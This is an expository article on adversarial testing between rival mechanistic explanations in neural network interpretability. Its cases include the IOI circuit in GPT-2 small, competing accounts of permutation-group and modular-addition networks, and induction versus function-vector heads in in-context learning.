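# Adversarial tests between rival mechanistic explanations of the same neural network behaviour

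## When do two mechanistic explanations of one behaviour conflict?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by finding the internal parts responsible and working out what each one computes. A mechanistic explanation names the parts of a mechanism, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the behaviour. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) takes this definition from the philosophy of science.

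Researchers sometimes explain the same behaviour of a network in two different ways, each supported by experiments. In an adversarial test, they choose an experiment because the two explanations predict different results for it, and they fix the predictions before running it. This is only possible if the explanations really disagree, and it can be hard to tell whether they do.

### Inside a language model

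Most of the networks in question are transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position from the first layer to the last. Every layer reads from this list and adds its result to it. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head gives every earlier token a weight and copies information from the tokens it weights most, which researchers call "attending" to them. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. At the end, the model turns the numbers at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each.

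A network's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input. A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent one concept. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people also use "feature" for the property of the input that the direction tracks. An experimenter can delete or add only the direction. A circuit is a subset of the network's components, with their connections, that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour.

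Finding a concept in a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner suggest that if someone threw block letters into a pond, a person with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, although nothing in the pond uses the word. To learn what causes an output, one has to change something inside the model and see whether the output changes.

### Ablation, patching and steering

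Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures how much the behaviour degrades. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation sets it to an average over reference inputs, and resample ablation sets it to the value it took on some other input. The choice matters because later layers may rely on the average output as a constant, in which case setting it to zero disrupts them for reasons unrelated to the component's job. Perhaps for this reason, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy in *Interpretability in the Wild* and used mean ablation instead.

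Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another. In the example that *PatchLens* (2026) gives for non-specialists, the model runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it continues with "Paris", and on "The Colosseum is in", which it continues with "Rome". In a third run, again on the Colosseum prompt, the experimenter overwrites the activation at one layer and position with its Eiffel Tower value. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that spot carried information that separates the two landmarks. (When the copied value stands for a variable in a proposed algorithm, researchers speak of an interchange intervention.)

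Activation patching tests different things depending on the direction of copying, a point that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider underrated. Copying a component's activation from a normal run into a corrupted one shows whether the component suffices to restore the behaviour, while copying from a corrupted run into a normal one shows whether the behaviour needs the component. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, corrupting one has no effect, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. Two teams could therefore patch the same component in opposite directions and report opposite findings without disagreeing.

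Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts it, and measures how the model's behaviour changes, for instance how often it refuses requests. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier work that the effect can be strong on some inputs and absent or unwanted on others. Even a dependable effect supports only a modest conclusion. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), if changing the activations at some layer changes refusal, this shows that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that one has found *the* refusal mechanism.

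### Indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues used ablation and patching to study indirect object identification (IOI), which has become one of the field's most studied tasks. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". They measured success by the logit difference, logit(Mary) − logit(John), averaged over sentences generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences and ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 makes Mary about 35 times as probable as John. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80% for the same model on IOI, probably because it requires the right name to outscore the whole vocabulary rather than just the other name.

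Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation in the form of a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Three of these classes perform the main steps of the computation. Duplicate Token Heads detect that John has occurred twice. S-Inhibition Heads (S for the subject, John) pass this information to later heads, which then give John less weight. Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

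To check the circuit, the team mean-ablated all the attention heads outside it and ran what was left. They measured faithfulness as the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) is that of the circuit alone. A smaller gap is better. The gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept a respectable 87% of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit, which lacked some of the heads that the team thought belonged there, had a gap of only 0.1. Knocking out further heads showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, which the faithfulness measure had not revealed. This is a mild case of non-identifiability, where the accepted criteria admit more than one explanation.

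### Accounts that differ and are both true

Suppose two teams publish different accounts of IOI. In one, the model finds the names, drops the repeated one and outputs the remaining name. The other lists 26 attention heads and what each writes into the residual stream. These accounts don't conflict, because the second describes how the network carries out the first. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that work on single neurons, features, circuits and whole populations of units is compatible because it describes computation at different scales. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has one true decomposition.

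Researchers disagree about how far this tolerance should extend. Sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express activations as a longer list of mostly inactive candidate features, produce coarser or finer lists depending on the experimenter's settings. Williams and colleagues do not consider this a failure, because different lists may serve different purposes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one. They conclude that an assumption behind earlier work had failed. Both readings seem right, but for different claims. Two lists conflict if each team claims to have recovered the network's own basic units, but not if each offers a convenient description.

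Two accounts can also cover different inputs, in which case they need not conflict. Wang and colleagues tried prompts in which Mary, too, occurs twice, by adding a sentence about her ("Mary had a good day") between the one that introduces the two names and the one the model has to complete. The model then preferred John in 23.4% of cases, against 0.7% on ordinary IOI prompts. The S-Inhibition Heads also attended to Mary's second occurrence, which the original account does not cover. A different account of these prompts would not conflict with the original account of the ordinary ones. Accounts of different networks need not conflict either. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family, the team found a small set of heads that directly affect the output, but not all of them attend to the two names. This is evidence against a claim about GPT-2 models in general,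 but not against the claim about GPT-2 small.

Two explanations are most easily mistaken for rivals when each describes one part of a single computation. The S-Inhibition Heads send two signals, one carrying the identity of the repeated name and the other its position. Wang and colleagues found that both matter, but that position matters more. If one team had found the identity signal and another the position signal, their papers would have seemed to conflict. They would actually have conflicted only if one team had claimed that its signal was the only one, because that claim implies that scrambling the other signal changes nothing.

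### Accounts that cannot both be true

Two explanations are rivals if at least one possible experiment would come out differently depending on which is right. Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for a set of hypotheses that no available interaction with the model can tell apart. They give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but can be distinguished with a magnet. Two explanations that current tools cannot distinguish may therefore still be rivals.

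An invented case shows how narrow the difference can be. Take a model that does the IOI task with a logit difference of 3.5, and a late attention head H that attends to Mary and adds 2.0 to that difference. Another head, K, contributes nothing on any ordinary prompt. According to the sole-source account, H supplies its 2.0 and no other head can replace it. According to the standby account, H supplies its 2.0, but K takes over when H's output is missing and makes up 70% of the loss. The two accounts predict the same attention patterns and the same outputs for every sentence anyone might type in. They predict these logit differences under mean ablation:

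| Experiment | Sole-source account | Standby account |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Ablate K | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Ablate H | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Ablate H and K | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Only ablating H alone yields a discriminating prediction, a result that one account expects and the other rules out. Patching H's normal output into a run on unrelated names would not help, since both accounts predict that Mary's lead should rise by 2.0. Proponents of the two accounts also need to agree on how to ablate H. If Mary's lead fell to 1.5 after a zero ablation, that might mean that nothing replaced H, or that K could have replaced it but the unnatural zero disrupted the layers after H.

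Something similar happened in a real network. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called Backup Name Movers, took over. Unlike in the invented network, the division between main and backup heads was not clean, since half of the eight backup heads they identified already behaved much like Name Movers before the knockout. Even so, an explanation that treated the Name Movers as the only source of the behaviour would have failed.

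Sometimes a new input can distinguish two explanations without an intervention. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model and a toy dataset in which every man is a doctor and every doctor is a man. A neuron that is active for all of them might track profession or gender, and the model is biased only if the neuron tracks profession. A sentence about a male nurse can distinguish the two explanations, which the dataset cannot do.

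### What makes a test adversarial

The word "adversarial" has an older use in machine learning, where an adversarial example is an input designed to make a model fail. The prompts with two Marys are adversarial in that sense. Wang and colleagues derived them from their own circuit, and the model's errors gave that circuit some support, but the test involved no second explanation. The researchers conceded that, with enough effort, someone could have found the prompts without the circuit.

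An adversarial test also differs from a team's check on its own hypothesis. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for candidate components, from confirmatory patching, which corrupts everything outside a proposed circuit and checks that the behaviour survives. A confirmatory test is worth running because it can fail. But if the test left H and K intact, the sole-source and standby accounts would both pass, so a pass gives no evidence about which is right.

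Committing to predictions in advance is a separate practice, and one team can do it alone. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for numerical thresholds set before the analysis, because a claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way and its holders cannot quietly narrow it afterwards. This commitment matters more when there are rival explanations. If ablating H in the invented case gave 2.9, a defender of the sole-source account might answer that another head must have compensated. That answer is the standby account, and a number written down beforehand (formally, preregistration) makes it clear that the defender has switched accounts.

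### Calls for stricter inference

Researchers have called for explanations that evidence could prove wrong since at least 2020, when Morcos and Leavitt's *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* criticised the field for relying on intuition and attractive pictures. One of their examples was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input a network supposedly used. Earlier work had found that many methods produced nearly the same map after all the network's parameters were reset to random values, so the maps could hardly be showing what the network had learned.

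Their remedy was to rank hypotheses from weakest to strongest. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function" is the weakest, since nothing could refute it. A stronger hypothesis predicts that ablating neurons selective for some feature lowers accuracy. The strongest version compares two hypotheses. If the network relies on single neurons, ablating those selective for curves should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If it relies on combinations of neurons, removing a direction spread over many of them should reduce accuracy more. This already has the form of a test between rivals, though the same two authors wrote both hypotheses as an illustration.

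*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) counts an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it is falsifiable, causal and about real entities inside the model. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) then asked which of two competing explanations one should prefer, prompted by two published accounts of one model that propose mutually inconsistent mechanisms. They list virtues to judge explanations by, including simplicity, success on new data and being hard to vary, meaning that one cannot easily adjust the explanation to fit a contrary result. These virtues help rank explanations, but two explanations can score about equally on them, and then only an experiment can decide between them.

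The 2026 papers discuss which conclusions an experiment can justify. Lee and colleagues accept that causal methods meet the 2020 standard better than saliency maps did, but object that several distinct features often appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to pick the true cause. Lin and Liu want researchers to state the assumptions each causal claim depends on. They found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of ten papers they examined, nor in a further thirty. This evidence is limited, because they picked the ten by hand and the coders of the thirty worked from titles, abstracts and publication details.

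Hu and colleagues come closest to asking for adversarial tests. They argue that an ablation or patching effect shows that a component matters but may fit several accounts of what it does, so researchers should design interventions that distinguish those accounts. They use a 2016 study of mice by Li and colleagues as an example to follow. Activity in a motor area on both sides of the brain predicts the animal's next movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, the two might back each other up, or each might depend on the other. Silencing one side disturbed the activity only briefly. After both were silenced, it did not recover before the delay period ended, which suggested that the two sides are partly redundant and that each can restore the other. Hu and colleagues want interpretability researchers to specify, in the same way, where an effect should appear, which later quantities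 should change and which should stay the same. They ask this of researchers who hold a hypothesis, but do not ask that those who hold a rival one agree to the test.

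## What happened when researchers explained the same small networks differently?

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns small networks that learn to combine permutations (rearrangements of a few objects). In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that these networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) copied the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded instead that the networks work out which objects cannot be in which places. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found a structure that explains most of what both teams had seen.

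The papers mention no predictions that the teams agreed on beforehand, so this was not an adversarial test. The teams were in contact, though. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for discussions and Nanda for encouraging them to criticise his work freely.

### Rearranging five objects

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to rearrange five objects, called permutations. Applying one permutation and then another gives a permutation called their product, and the order usually matters. With this product, the permutations form a group called S5. One member changes nothing, and every member has an inverse that undoes it.

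The network receives two permutations, x and y, and has to pick their product xy (apply y first, then x) from the 120 possible answers. It has one hidden layer, here of 128 neurons. Each neuron i adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, replaces a negative sum with zero (an operation called ReLU), and passes the result on with a separate weight for each answer z:

logit(z) = bias(z) + Σᵢ uᵢ(z) · ReLU[lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y)]

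Explaining the network means explaining its left embeddings l, right embeddings r and output weights u. The network has only 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can check a claim on every one, which nobody can do for a language model.

The two accounts use different parts of group theory. A subgroup is a group inside a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave object 5 in place 5. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. The cosets of this subgroup divide the 120 permutations into five sets of 24, either by where object 5 ends up or by which object ends up in place 5, depending on the side on which one multiplies.

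A representation assigns a square matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their product. It is irreducible if it does not split into representations with smaller matrices. S5 has seven irreducible representations. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign representation assigns +1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. The standard representation comes from five points in four-dimensional space that are all the same distance apart, like the four corners of a regular tetrahedron in three dimensions. Each permutation of the points corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the space, and so to a 4 × 4 matrix. Multiplying each of these matrices by the permutation's sign gives the sign-standard representation. The remaining three representations use 5 × 5 or 6 × 6 matrices.

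### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network converts x and y into matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), multiplies them to get ρ(xy), and scores each answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). When z = xy, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

Their evidence came mainly from one network trained on S5. Its logits correlated with the traces that the account predicts for the sign representation (0.509) and the standard representation (0.767), and with no others. These two patterns explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. The embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, which matches the number of entries in one 4 × 4 matrix and one 1 × 1 matrix. Ablation also supported the account. When the team removed the part of the hidden activations that matched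 ρ(xy) for the standard representation, the loss (a measure of error) rose from 0.0000024 to 7.55, higher than the 4.79 expected from a network that rated all 120 answers equally. Removing the parts that matched ρ(x) and ρ(y) alone made no difference.

The account was weakest in explaining the multiplication. The ρ(xy) component accounted for only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons that handled the standard representation. Wu and colleagues later objected that the account treats the ReLU step, where the multiplication would have to happen, as a black box.

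Stander and colleagues examined the numbers that enter each neuron. An embedding could take 120 different values, one for each permutation, but they found that almost every neuron's embeddings took only a handful, one for each coset of some subgroup. In their worked example, let k be the place where y puts object 5, and let j be the place whose object x then moves to place 1. The neuron receives 2k − 6 from the right embedding and 6 − 2j from the left, which add up to 2(k − j). This is zero exactly when k = j, that is, when the product xy puts object 5 in place 1. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so the explanation requires further neurons, such as one with the signs reversed. Both neurons output zero if object 5 ends up in place 1, and one of them is active if it does not. There are 25 combinations of an object and a place, and ruling out the false ones identifies the product. In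 effect, the network scores each answer by how many cosets it shares with the product.

The team trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the permutations of six objects. More than 99.2% of neurons met the team's criterion for concentration on the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the neurons that failed it left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S5 networks, and the other two still reached 98% and 99%.

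They also argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fits the coset account equally well. They proved that the number of shared cosets correlates with the traces, so the logits would resemble traces even if the network never multiplied matrices. They looked for stored matrices and matrix multiplication and found neither, except for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. The matrix account also did not explain why embeddings should be constant on cosets.

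Chughtai and colleagues' paper came first, so it does not answer this objection, but Wu and colleagues also raised one against the coset explanation. A function that is constant on the cosets of a subgroup normally mixes several irreducible representations, and it can always include the trivial one as a constant offset. Yet each neuron in these networks contained only one representation. Each account therefore failed to explain something that the other team had correctly observed.

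### Interventions that both accounts could pass

Stander and colleagues did not rely on observation alone. They altered the networks in ways chosen to test specific properties of the coset mechanism, and the results matched their expectations. Wu and colleagues then repeated the interventions on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, that is, to keep only the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except the whole group and the one that contains only zero, which leaves the coset account nothing to work with. The mean accuracies, each over 128 training runs, were as follows:

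| Intervention | Permutations of five objects (Stander and colleagues) | Addition modulo 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
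| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every effect goes in the same direction in both columns, but some of the effects have little to do with cosets. Swapping the embeddings, for example, harms any network that has learned different tables for its two inputs. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss even further. This seemed to be stronger evidence, and Stander and colleagues counted it among the facts that the matrix account does not predict. But ReLU(s) equals (s + |s|)/2. If the s/2 parts cancel across neurons, as they do on Wu and colleagues' account, the replacement doubles the signal, and a network that already answers correctly becomes more confident.

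The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but they didn't distinguish it from the matrix account. Chughtai and colleagues held that networks trained on modular addition also multiply matrices, so a defender of the matrix account could have cited the right-hand column as support.

### Rho-sets

Wu and colleagues found that the earlier teams had each described one side of a more specific structure. A rho-set is a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation ρ merely permute. The five evenly spaced points are a rho-set for the standard representation, since each of its matrices moves every point onto one of the five. In the networks that fit the account, each neuron has two points b and b′ from such a set, and its embeddings and output weights are, up to scaling,

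l(x) = b · ρ(x)a,  r(y) = −a · ρ(y)b′,  u(z) = −b · ρ(z)b′

where a is a fixed vector. These formulas contain both earlier findings. The embeddings use the matrix entries of a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. And because ρ only moves the five points among themselves, each embedding takes at most five values, one per coset, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues proved that the converse also holds: an embedding with both properties must have this form.

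For a single embedding, then, the new account is logically equivalent to the two old observations taken together. It adds how the neurons fit together. There is a neuron (or a group of neurons acting as one) for every pair of points, and the vector a is the same for all of them. Summing over the pairs gives

logit(z) = −Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] · ReLU[a · (b − b′)]

For the right answer, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the permutation that changes nothing. Terms with b = b′ vanish because their ReLU factor is zero. If the points lie at distance 1 from the centre, b · b′ is −1/4 for any two different points, so every remaining term adds a quarter of its ReLU factor to the logit. For a wrong answer, the permutation moves some points onto others. The product in those terms is 1 instead of −1/4, so they subtract their full ReLU factor. The formula depends on x, y and z only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the right answer leads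 by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs.

### Compact proofs

To test the account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a guarantee about accuracy. They took this method, compact proofs, from earlier work by Gross and colleagues. One can always establish a small network's accuracy by running every input, but this requires no understanding. If an explanation is right, it should allow a shorter calculation. They wrote a program, the verifier, that receives the network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on accuracy:

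1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealised network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can depart from the idealised ones, in the ways that could overturn the result.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin exceeds that limit. On these the real network must be right, and their share of all inputs is the bound.

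A false explanation cannot produce a false guarantee, because if the idealised network is a poor match for the real one, the limit in step 3 is large and the bound is low. The rho-set account saves time in step 2 because the margin is the same for all inputs, so one run of the idealised network is enough.

The team trained 100 networks on S5. Running every input gave a mean accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds on average. The rho-set verifier took 0.75 seconds and gave a mean accuracy bound of 50.4%, while the verifier for the coset account gave 0% for every network. The rho-set bound was near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others, and it reached at least 95% for 45 of the 100.

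The researchers found that many of the failures departed from the account in one of two ways: the vector a varied between neurons, or some pairs of points had no neuron. With these networks excluded, the mean bound for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. I would not read that figure as the explanation's success rate, and neither do Wu and colleagues, who claim to understand roughly half of the networks. The explanation fitted networks trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects less well, and 78% of them showed one of the two departures. The 0.75 seconds exclude the time needed to find the explanation. The team ran an automated search for it several times per network and kept the result with the best bound.

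### What a bound of zero does not show

A bound of 0% is weak evidence against the coset account, because the account leaves a lot unspecified and the verifier has to assume the worst case for all of it. The account requires a neuron's two inputs to cancel when the product lies in the shared coset, but does not specify how large their sum should be otherwise. It also requires lower output weights for answers inside that coset, but does not specify how much lower. The account's idealised networks did favour the right answer, but by less than the real logits could differ from the idealised ones.

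Wu and colleagues also had to translate their rivals' informal account into a program themselves, and they concede that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. Because the coset account does not mention the bias term, they trained networks without one for this comparison, but the bound stayed at zero. A low bound can therefore result from an incomplete explanation or a clumsy proof. It is harder to prove a high bound without knowing the mechanism.

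### Which representations the networks learn

The new account also addressed a puzzle in the 2023 results. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to be equally likely to learn the standard and sign-standard representations, since both have four dimensions. But over 50 training runs, the networks learned the standard one much more often.

On the rho-set account, the number of neurons matters more than the number of dimensions. The smallest rho-set has five points for the standard representation and ten for the sign-standard one. With one neuron per pair of points, a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 neurons for the standard representation and 10² = 100 for the sign-standard one, which is most of a 128-neuron layer. Wu and colleagues report that ranking all the representations by the size of their smallest rho-set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them.

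This is good support, but the frequencies were public before the explanation existed. The order in the middle of the list is also weak evidence, because Chughtai and colleagues describe the sign-standard and the two five-dimensional representations as about equally common. One of the five-dimensional representations has a smallest rho-set of 12 points and would need 144 neurons, more than the layer has. Networks that learned it presumably used an incomplete set.

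### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute arose over modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues proposed what researchers now call the clock account, in which the network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k is a whole number. On this account, the network adds the angles of the two inputs, a and b, the way a clock's hour hand moves from 10 to 1 in three hours. It then scores each possible answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)). The circle itself is not in dispute, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found it.

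Adding angles in this way requires the network to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without it by training two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention weights. They proposed the pizza account of the constant-attention network, in which it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, and its direction gives a + b. But if the two points are nearly opposite each other, the average falls near the centre and its direction is hard to read. The score is therefore |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), the clock score times a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs.

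Zhong and colleagues derived two measurements from these formulas. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in the two input embeddings. It should be close to 100% for a pizza, which treats both inputs alike, and lower for a clock. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's logit varies among input pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its overall variation. Low values suggest a pizza. The constant-attention network scored 99.37% on gradient symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, while the ordinary network scored 33.36% and 0.85. When the team restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%.

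They also stated that if the measurements disagreed, distance irrelevance should decide whether a network is a pizza, and symmetric gradients should rule out a clock. This resembles a decision rule for an adversarial test, but they wrote it after examining the networks.

So far the clock and the pizza had described different networks and did not conflict. They became rivals when Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that the clock account was false even for a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues grouped that network's neurons by k and plotted the inputs to each group, before ReLU, for all 59 × 59 pairs of numbers. The pairs should lie on a circle if the network had already added angles, or fill a disc if it had added the points themselves. They filled a disc, and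 two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, just as in the published pizza network.

The team then compared 703 trained networks and found that neurons in both kinds of transformer respond most strongly when a and b are close together. Networks that keep the two inputs separate until the hidden layer instead produced a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Since the disc is a flattened projection of the torus, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that all these networks share one family of shapes. They also proved that the clock cannot arise in the first layer if each neuron receives the sum of one wave in a and one in b, and the waves meet certain symmetry conditions. The proof assumes these conditions, and the evidence that they hold is empirical.

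The two transformers' hidden layers have the same shape, but their outputs still differ in the ways that Zhong and colleagues measured. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), grants that clocks and pizzas differ at a low level but argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. In the published pizza network, for example, one group of neurons responds to numbers about four apart, and several such groups together identify the answer. The paper calls these evenly spaced sets of numbers approximate cosets. This somewhat weakens Wu and colleagues' use of addition modulo 53 as a case without cosets, since a defender of the coset account could reply that approximate ones are enough.

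### Predictions the camps could have registered

In the dispute over permutations, the two camps could have committed to conflicting predictions before anyone trained a network. Two simple measurements would have separated them:

| Measurement | Matrix account | Coset account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of values an embedding takes over the 120 permutations | No reason for it to be small | One per coset, often five | One per coset in most neurons |
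| Irreducible representations in one neuron | One | Usually several | One |

Each side would have made one correct prediction and one incorrect one, which would have suggested a combined account before either had published a complete mechanism. For modular addition, the corresponding prediction concerns the shape of the inputs to the hidden layer, which should form a circle under the clock explanation and a disc under the pizza explanation.

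A different intervention could have tested the rival accounts more strictly. It would randomly reassign the five values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in Stander and colleagues' example among the cosets, in matching ways on the left and right so that the two inputs still cancel when they should. All neurons that check the same object and place would get the same reassignment, but each such combination would get a different one. On the coset account, accuracy should survive, because it matters only whether the sum is zero. On the rho-set account, the neurons would no longer share the vector a, so the right answer's lead would become uneven and could vanish on some inputs. Defenders of the matrix account would have had to work out how a single ReLU step multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices before they could make a prediction.

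## What do the disputes over language models turn on?

Researchers cannot test a language model on every input, so they have to choose a set of prompts, a measure of success and a way of removing components. Two teams that choose differently can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. These choices explain much of the disagreement about how language models learn from examples, how they add numbers and where they store facts, but some of it is real disagreement about how the models work.

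### Two accounts of learning from the prompt

Given "hot: cold, big: small, early:", a language model will usually continue with "late". Its weights have not changed, so it must have picked up the task from the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, attributed it mainly to induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and "Ada" later appears again, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next.

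The first evidence came from small models with one to three layers and no MLPs. Induction heads appeared during training at about the point where in-context learning improved, and removing them made it worse. Olsson and colleagues also argued by elimination, since in two-layer models of this kind they saw only one other serious candidate, a more basic type of copying head.

Hendel and colleagues and, independently, Todd and colleagues later found another candidate. Some attention heads, called function-vector heads, write what looks like a summary of the task into the residual stream. Averaging each of these heads' outputs over many antonym prompts and adding up the averages gives a function vector. Adding this vector to the activations on a prompt with no examples can make the model produce antonyms.

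### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head a score for each kind. For the induction score, they fed the model a sequence of 50 random tokens twice in a row and measured how much attention the head paid to the token that an induction head should copy. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task, replaced the head's output with its average over intact prompts, and measured how much the replacement improved the model's prediction of the right answer.

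They took the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven models the two groups shared no heads, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score.

This correlation can make the results of an ablation study misleading. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), for example, describes zeroing the most induction-like 2% of heads in each layer and comparing the damage with that from zeroing an equal number of random heads. If zeroing the induction-like heads does more damage, the reason could be that they copy tokens, or that some of them also carry function vectors.

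Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran their ablations in two ways. They mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. They had computed the function-vector scores on 26 other tasks, to avoid testing heads on the tasks used to select them. First, they removed the highest-scoring heads of each kind. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, but both lowered it more than removing random heads, and the two effects converged as more heads were removed.

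They then repeated the experiment, but when removing one kind of head, they spared any that also ranked in the top 2% of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably. The two kinds had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap widened in larger models.

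A defender of induction heads could reply that the function-vector heads left intact, which also score fairly high on induction, took over the copying. But ablating the function-vector heads instead lowered accuracy even though the strongest induction heads were all still in place, which makes this reply less plausible.

### The choice of metric

Olsson and colleagues measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than its accuracy on tasks, because a model that learns from context should predict better with more context. Yin and Steinhardt call this measure the token-loss difference. When they used it in place of accuracy, the order of the two kinds of head reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as model size increased.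 Yin and Steinhardt consider the metric the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones.

The reversal makes sense because long texts repeat names and phrases, which a copying head predicts well, whereas the answer "late" does not occur anywhere in the antonym prompt. Olsson and colleagues also noticed that ablating most of the *other* attention heads appeared to increase in-context learning, as measured by the token-loss difference. Their explanation was that context and ordinary prediction can both supply some of the same tokens. If an ablation damages ordinary prediction, context has more left to contribute, so the measured benefit of context grows while the model as a whole gets worse.

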